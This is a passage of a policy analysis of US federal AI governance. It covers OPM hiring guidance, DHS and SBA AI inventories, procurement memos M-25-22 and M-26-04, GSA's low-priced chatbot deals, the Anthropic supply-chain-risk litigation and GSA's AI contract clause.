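| Checking a file before a job offer | Staff verify any problem against the source documents before acting on it |
| Analyzing past hiring | No decision about an individual depends on the analysis |

OPM accepts that M-25-21 presumes hiring uses to be high-impact, and that human oversight alone does not remove the label. It argues that when an official independently reviews the evidence and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the result, the justification for the decision comes from the official rather than the AI's output. If officials merely approve the software's output, OPM wants agencies to treat the use as high-impact. Agencies must still document each determination, and OPM supplies sample wording. OPM consulted OMB on its memo,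 but says that its views are not official OMB determinations and that M-25-21 prevails in any conflict.

This reading of M-25-21 is defensible, given the memo's footnote on AI that is only part of a process, but it is hard to apply. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and reading each application carefully takes 15 minutes, or 100 hours in all. If AI summaries cut the reading to three minutes each, the official saves 80 hours but can hardly have reviewed every application in full. OPM also asks agencies to check accuracy by sampling, enough "to support the official's reliance" on the output, but an official who relies on a summary has not done a fully independent review.

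The advice on ranking is the weakest part. An official may certify a score after checking "in summary form" how the software derived it. That check can confirm that the software followed the scoring plan, but it doesn't assess the applicant, and the ranking can decide who gets an interview. It would make more sense to presume that such a score is a principal basis for the decision, even when an official has certified it.

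Commenting on the memo, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that clear instructions were generally a positive step, but that a tool could greatly affect an outcome and still not be subject to the safeguards. One of his examples was the evaluation of individual applicants. He added that labeling a tool high-impact requires precautions but does not forbid its use, a point also made in OPM's memo.

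OPM bases its case on slow hiring. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, writes that agencies were "overly cautious" and assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. He says hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and argues that a personnel officer who tries something new takes the blame if it fails, while others benefit if it works. In his example, the software highlights the relevant lines of a résumé and the official still considers the whole application. Few people would object to this modest use, but the memo goes considerably further.

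### Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security has the most contested inventory. In January 2026 it listed 238 AI uses, 86 of them for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that the department classed 51 of the active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 were presumed high-impact, but the department determined that they were not. Many of those 46 belong to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

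One is ELITE, an ICE tool that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants. The department's reason is that the outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for action. Officers check the leads before deciding what to do. Another is a network of surveillance towers whose software detects people near the border and alerts agents. The department's reason is that the software only signals that something it was trained to detect is present.

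Emily Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, disputes both determinations in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). She argues that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so alerts determine where they go, and that people cannot review an output without being influenced by it.

Her general claim about influence is too broad, because it would make almost any useful output a principal basis. The argument about the towers is stronger, because without the alert the agents would often have no reason to go to that spot. ELITE is a closer case. If an officer already has a warrant for someone and the tool only finds the address, the warrant justifies the arrest. But Froude cites reporting by 404 Media that ICE uses the app to map possible deportation targets in an area. If the map determines which streets agents visit, the department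 omits something important when it describes the output as address data.

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and CBP agents have used since May 2025 to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. The Department of Homeland Security does call it high-impact, but in January 2026 ICE had not finished the impact assessment, the monitoring arrangements, the fail-safe or the appeal process. Under M-25-21, an impact assessment should come before deployment, but agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices. Agents started using the app less than seven weeks after Vought signed the memo, so it could run for more than ten months before that deadline.

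The department posted its next version, dated 12 June 2026, in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the answers on safeguards but had also changed several labels.

| Tool | Change since January | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| CBP identity app for travelers | Downgraded from high-impact; answers on safeguards deleted | None |
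| Visa database with face recognition | Downgraded from high-impact | Works as a search function, not a principal basis |
| Airport security "Answer Engine" | Raised to high-impact; appeals marked as not applicable | None |
| ICE license plate reader | Moved from operation back to pilot; answers on safeguards deleted | None |
| ICE "Hurricane Score," which rates how likely people are to abscond | Retired | None |
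| ICE résumé screening | Retired | None |

The license plate reader had been in use since September 2025. Only limited pilots are exempt, and the department did not explain what had become smaller. ICE also revealed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although it had listed the tool in January as not yet deployed.

FedScoop describes the update as months late. But M-25-21 required agencies to document the practices by 3 April, while the inventory comes out yearly, so the department might have documented them on time, though it did not say that it had. Anex-Ries asked what had happened with these tools between April and July, and the department did not respond to FedScoop before publication.

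*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026), published in Just Security in October, argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet the administration's minimal standards of transparency. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GAO found the required information in the January version of the inventory. Both findings can be true, since an entry can be complete without being very informative. For Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that agents use on the street, ICE now answers that it has "sufficient monitoring protocols," but it gives no results and no error rate, which is the first thing an outsider would want to know. ICE also states that it does not train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates.

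The department gave written reasons for most of its January determinations and updated the inventory mid-year, which OMB encourages but does not require. Anex-Ries said other agencies could learn from the attempt. Some of the department's problems predate M-25-21. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the department did not verify its inventory entries. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the department's inspector general later found much the same.

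A revised Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so this power cannot lawfully replace M-25-21's procedure for waiving the seven practices. But the surveillance ban is the department's own rule, so M-25-21 would not prevent the officer from waiving it. An ICE spokesperson said that the agency's AI remained subject to governance and reporting requirements.

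### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration published no inventories of its AI uses for 2021 through 2024, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in May, recommended that the agency adopt policies to make sure it reports every year.

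In September the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency had not finished its AI strategy or generative AI policy, had not convened its governance board, and had no process for identifying high-impact uses, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported. The board was more than a year overdue. The inspector general also found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot model for detecting fraud in pandemic relief loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and M-25-21 supports that view, since its list of presumed high-impact uses includes fraud detection in government services. The managers could have argued that investigators make the actual decision, or that the pilot was exempt, but the agency had no process for producing the documentation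 that either argument requires.

The agency accepted all six recommendations. Its deputy chief information officer wrote that it was working to set up the necessary governance while balancing innovation with safety and privacy.

### Staff cuts and human review

OPM's advice and many of Homeland Security's determinations depend on an official having enough time to check the AI's work. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas would let AI agents run alone only with minimal privileges, sound risk management and continuous monitoring. An adviser at CBP told the same conference that he favored keeping humans involved.

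Rojas was speaking about IT work and was not announcing department policy. His remark does not show that anyone at Agriculture has stopped reviewing decisions about farmers' loans, for instance. But if reviewers in such a program ran out of time, the agency could no longer claim under M-25-21 that independent human judgment kept the AI from being a principal basis for its decisions. It would then have to apply all seven practices with the same reduced staff.

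The cuts may also have removed people who know how to test AI. Brookings found that at least a quarter of the government's AI-specific job listings since 2016 dated from 2024 or later, so many of those hires were probably still on probation, and therefore easier to fire, when the dismissals began in early 2025. Nobody has established how many of them left. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, when Brookings published its report, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

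### Enforcement

OMB can check on agencies through periodic accountability reviews and the determinations and waivers they report. It may have done so privately, but in public its officials have talked mainly about adoption. Several agencies responded to the April deadline by editing their inventories. According to FedScoop, some added detail about safeguards and others removed the high-impact label.

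The closest thing to a forced stop is ICE's retirement of two high-impact tools. One, the Hurricane Score, had been in use since 2019, and Wirtschafter guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. The other, a résumé tool, lasted only a few months. In January ICE was still working on the résumé tool's testing, impact assessment and independent review. By then, NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé screener, possibly the same one, sent recruits to field offices without training. ICE may have dropped the tool because it could not meet the safeguards, because it worked badly, or because ICE no longer needed it. M-25-21 does not require an agency to tell the public why it stopped using an AI tool.

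## Buying AI under memo M-25-22 and the rules that followed

Agencies buy much of their AI, and they can apply several of M-25-21's safeguards to a purchased system only if the vendor cooperates. In M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), Vought told agencies to require that cooperation in their contracts, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. He kept the framework of the earlier memo, M-24-18, but dropped most of its detailed terms on discrimination, incidents and generative AI.

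Events have since tested the memo's aims. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, obtained chatbots for a dollar or less per agency. In February 2026 Trump ordered every agency to stop using products from one supplier, Anthropic.

### Which contracts the memo covers

M-25-22 applies to contracts that result from solicitations, or requests for bids, issued on or after 30 September 2025. It applies to an older contract only if the agency uses an option to renew or extend it after that date. The Biden memo, Young's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), had the same general rule but also required agencies to make existing contracts for AI that affected rights or safety comply by 1 December 2024.

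The memo exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems, and common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that suggests text. To use the exemption for commercial products, an agency should check that the product is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. The memo covers an ordinary chatbot because, although widely available, it has no substantial purpose other than AI.

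### The steps of a purchase

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example decides to buy its fraud model. It first assembles a team, probably with experts in purchasing, IT, privacy, civil rights and law. The team must identify risks, including risks to the nine principles in Trump's 2020 order, and initially judge whether the likely uses are high-impact.

A footnote in M-25-22 misstates that test. It refers to AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, while the wording in M-25-21 is "a principal basis." M-25-21 prevails because the footnote is only meant to repeat that memo's definition. But an official who reads only the purchasing memo could overlook a model that is one of two main grounds for a decision.

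The agency then does market research, in which it should look beyond its usual suppliers and, where practicable, ask for demonstrations in realistic conditions. Vought encouraged agencies to specify results rather than methods, so this agency might ask for a model that catches 80 percent of fraudulent claims and flags at most 2 percent of honest ones, and let bidders choose the algorithm.

The agency must, when practicable, disclose in the solicitation that the planned use is high-impact. It must also tell bidders what documentation they must supply, which should be enough to complete the impact assessment. Before choosing a vendor, it must test the bidders' products "to the greatest extent practicable." For example, it could have every bidder's model score the same 10,000 settled claims without revealing which were fraudulent.

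The contract must let the agency keep testing after the award. The agency uses its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see, since it could then tune the model to pass. The vendor must provide access and time for the tests, or run them itself and report the results in enough detail for others to check. While the contract runs, the agency must watch for new risks to privacy and civil rights, and should periodically compare the model's value with its cost. Once the agency decides not to extend the contract, it should agree with the vendor on how to transfer the data, what format to use, and when access ends.

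### The terms that matter most

Contracts must state what the government and the vendor each own. The memo directs agencies to obtain the rights that their intended use requires, which can include rights to code and models produced under the contract, but it does not require the government to own the vendor's model. The fraud model's vendor would probably keep its basic software, while the agency would want rights to the version adjusted to its claims.

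Agencies should also make sure contracts permanently bar vendors from training public or commercial AI on non-public government data, or on the system's outputs, without the agency's explicit consent. Otherwise a vendor could use claimants' records to help train a product sold to private insurers, and models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data.

Vendor lock-in builds gradually. After three years, the fraud vendor might hold the results of 30,000 investigations in its own format. A competitor without those results would start with a worse model, so the first vendor could raise its price. Contracts must therefore address lock-in, for example through terms on handing over knowledge, moving data and models, and disclosing prices.

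Contracts for high-impact uses of AI must ensure compliance with M-25-21's seven practices. This requirement is the most important link between the two memos, because an agency can hardly monitor a model or explain a decision on appeal without a contractual right to the necessary information.

The preference for American AI is much vaguer. Agencies are to "maximize the use" of AI developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law allows, but the memo does not define such AI or state how much more an agency may pay for it. For example, the memo does not settle whether a product is American if an American company builds it on a Chinese model whose trained parameters anyone can download.

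### What changed from M-24-18

| Subject | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on agency data | Ban listed as a best practice | Ban belongs in each agency's process, which contracts must follow; limited to non-public data |
| Leaving a vendor | Terms on knowledge transfer, portability and pricing, including no fees for taking data out | Similar terms, but no mention of exit fees |
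| Serious AI incidents | Vendor reports within 72 hours, or promptly according to severity, where practicable | No specific term |
| Discrimination | Vendor supplies test results for demographic groups, where appropriate | General duty to consider and mitigate risks to civil rights |
| Publishing tests | Contract must not stop the agency from disclosing methods and results | Contract must not stop the agency from disclosing them internally |
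| New AI features | Agencies should require advance notice | Agencies should consider requiring it |
| Face recognition and other biometrics | Detailed terms on accuracy and lawful data | OMB to write a "playbook" |
| Generative AI for general use | Terms on labeling output, filtering harmful content and testing for misuse | OMB to write a "playbook" |
| Environmental impact | Agencies should consider it for general-use generative AI | Not mentioned |
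| American AI | No preference | Maximize its use |

Vought kept mostly terms that protect the government as a customer and cut mostly terms that protected the public from the product. The change on publishing test results could matter a lot. Under M-25-22 a vendor may insist that the fraud model's error rates stay inside the government, and M-25-21 does not require the agency to publish them either.

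An agency can still demand results for each demographic group, and the impact assessment gives it a reason to, but its staff now have to think of this themselves. Goodman's term "U-turn" is more accurate for this memo but still overstates the change, since testing, monitoring and the high-impact terms remain.

### "Woke AI" and memo M-26-04

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

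- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model is a nonpartisan tool. Its developer does not intentionally build partisan judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Vought issued the implementing memo, M-26-04, on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to request at least four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy; a summary of how the model, system or data works, including the risks the developer found; guidance for users; and a way to report outputs that break the principles. An agency may also ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions,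 its content filters, any changes to satisfy a foreign government's rules, and the results of bias tests.

Political bias results are among the memo's optional requests, so an agency can buy a model without seeing any. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstates this by describing the memo as directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias.

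Every solicitation for a language model issued after 11 December 2025 must include terms on the principles. Agencies should add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending a contract. They should also make the terms "material" to eligibility and payment, which helps them terminate a vendor's contract if it refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

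The administration argues that officials need accurate answers and that some developers have put social goals ahead of accuracy. The order's main example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. A government buyer can reasonably object to that failure. But the mandatory terms apply only to language models, and agencies decide whether to apply them to image generators.

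Critics object mainly to the second principle. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people," as Will reported in *'Hallelujah'* (2026). She worried that officials could refuse to work with a vendor by labeling content ideological. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized the memo as too lenient because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires too little scrutiny of existing contracts.

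Measurement is difficult even for a well-meaning tester. M-26-04 mentions paired prompts, such as requests for a speech in favor of a tax cut and a speech against it. If a model refuses 40 of 500 conservative requests and 10 of the matching liberal ones, the vendor would need to explain the difference. Factual questions are harder to test, because an answer that gives equal space to both sides of a dispute may look neutral and still mislead if most of the evidence supports one side. The two principles then conflict, and the memo does not rank them.

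The memo is milder than the order's title suggests. It sets no minimum score for models, discourages agencies from demanding model weights, and mostly calls for documents that large developers already publish. No agency is publicly known to have ended a contract because a model broke the principles. In August 2025, before the memo came out, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked Vought to bar federal use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, citing antisemitic posts it had produced. GSA announced a deal for Grok the following month.

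### Shared tools and dollar chatbots

M-25-22 gave GSA until 12 July 2025 to plan public buying guides, but set no deadline for the guides themselves. It also gave GSA until 20 October to build a repository where agencies could share contract language and negotiated prices. Only executive agencies have access to the repository. M-26-04, issued seven weeks after the repository deadline, still said that GSA's sample transparency terms would go into a shared repository "when available."

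The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "procurement toolbox," run by GSA in coordination with OMB, that would let any agency choose among several models. In August, GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from competing companies, which completes at least the main part of that task. The plan also called for purchasing guidelines that would limit contracts to developers of objective language models, and OMB issued those in M-26-04. A third task was to make advanced models available to every employee whose work could benefit from them. The large chatbot rollouts that OMB has described are progress toward that goal, but they do not show that agencies have reached it.

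GSA's OneGov program negotiates with a supplier on behalf of the whole government. In 2025 it announced several very cheap AI deals.

| Product | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | 6 August | $1 per agency for a year |
| Anthropic's Claude | 12 August | $1 per agency |
| Google's Gemini for Government | 21 August | $0.47 per agency, through 2026 |
| xAI's Grok | 25 September | $0.42 per agency for 18 months |

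Microsoft also offered its Copilot assistant free for up to a year to agencies that already had its most expensive government license.

These prices helped agencies adopt AI quickly and let them compare several products at almost no cost, which suits the memo's call for testing. The deals fit less well with its aims of promoting competition and avoiding lock-in. M-25-22 suggests in a footnote that agencies favor vendors who avoid bulk pricing, tying arrangements and exclusive discounts that concentrate spending. OneGov is a bulk arrangement by design, and Microsoft's offer rewarded agencies for a license they already held. A small company would struggle to match a price of $1, and federal rules don't require competing quotes for purchases that small.

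The price may rise sharply at renewal. If a department with 50,000 users later paid $20 per user per month, its bill would rise from $1 a year to $12 million. By then its staff might have built hundreds of custom assistants and procedures around the product. The department could protect itself by agreeing on a renewal price in advance, keeping its prompts and files in a portable form, and running a second product alongside the first. M-25-22 recommends precautions like these, but the low introductory price makes them easy to neglect.

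### The order to stop using Anthropic

Anthropic had a contract to supply the Pentagon with its Claude language models. Defense officials asked it to permit "all lawful use." SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or the development of fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Trump told agencies on 27 February 2026 to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology," giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work.

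GSA ended Anthropic's OneGov deal, and the Treasury Department publicly cut ties, according to the company's legal complaint, excerpted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*. The legal basis for the designation was unclear at first. The law firm Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic assumed the government was relying on section 3252 of title 10, a defense procurement law. The company argued that the law could not govern how contractors used Claude for other customers.

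Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* describes the first case. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and Trump's directive to all agencies. GSA then restored Anthropic to USAi and to its main catalog of approved suppliers. On 27 August the judge struck down the designation and permanently barred its enforcement. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on AI, according to Huamani's (2026) *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

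The second case concerned section 4713 of title 41, which defines supply chain risk more broadly than section 3252. It covers manipulation by any person, while section 3252 refers to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary." On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions it considered authorized by the contract. The CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

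After that ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. Yang reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫* that the California order against the wider ban was still in force. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

OMB's purchasing memos played little part in any of this. M-25-22 does not cover national security systems, and it gives no procedure for excluding a supplier from the whole government. Its suggested reasons for retiring an AI system are cost, changing needs, new vendor requirements and performance. A military buyer may well decide that a vendor's restrictions make a product unsuitable, but that does not explain why a civilian agency unaffected by those restrictions should drop it. In M-26-04, OMB told agencies to request each vendor's acceptable use policy, so it evidently expected vendors to set some limits.

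The episode supports the memo's warnings about lock-in. Some agencies could apparently stop using Claude immediately, while Trump gave the Defense Department and others six months. Any agency that had built its work around one company's model now had a reason to plan for losing it suddenly, even if the model worked well.

### GSA's contract clause

On 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's directive, GSA proposed a standard AI clause for its contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *AI for Government* (2026) warned that the clause would override a seller's commercial terms, including terms the government had already accepted. The draft also barred an AI system from refusing to produce an output because of its vendor's discretionary policies. Applied literally, that would have prevented the kind of restriction that Anthropic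 had insisted on. On American AI, the draft only repeated the words "developed and produced in the United States" and cited M-25-22.

After companies asked for more time, GSA postponed the clause, and in June it published a much-revised draft. The new draft covered only language models that process government data and removed the ban on refusals, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. GSA received more than 75 comments on the new draft. Palantir, which sells data software to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia, the chipmaker, argued that obligations should depend on the data rather than on who made the model.

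GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The text became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalog of suppliers in November. A formal rulemaking with public comment is still to come.

Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes the main changes. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared. Vendors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective and to have them acknowledge uncertainty. They need to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the vendor is liable for the cost of removing the model only up to 25 percent of the affected order. The government may still test models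 for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the final version left less opportunity for political misuse, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. His assessment seems right, because a vendor can meet a "reasonable efforts" standard and a court can apply it, whereas the power to suspend a model at any time gives the official who uses it much more discretion.

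The clause also restores part of what Vought cut from M-24-18. A vendor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It also has seven days to report any change that materially increases a model's bias, weakens its safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. M-24-18's incident reports covered more kinds of harm, including injury and damage to infrastructure, and more kinds of AI. The fraud model from the earlier example would probably fall outside GSA's clause, because software that only scores claims is not a language model. If it began to flag thousands of honest claimants after an update, the vendor would have to tell the agency only if the contract required it.
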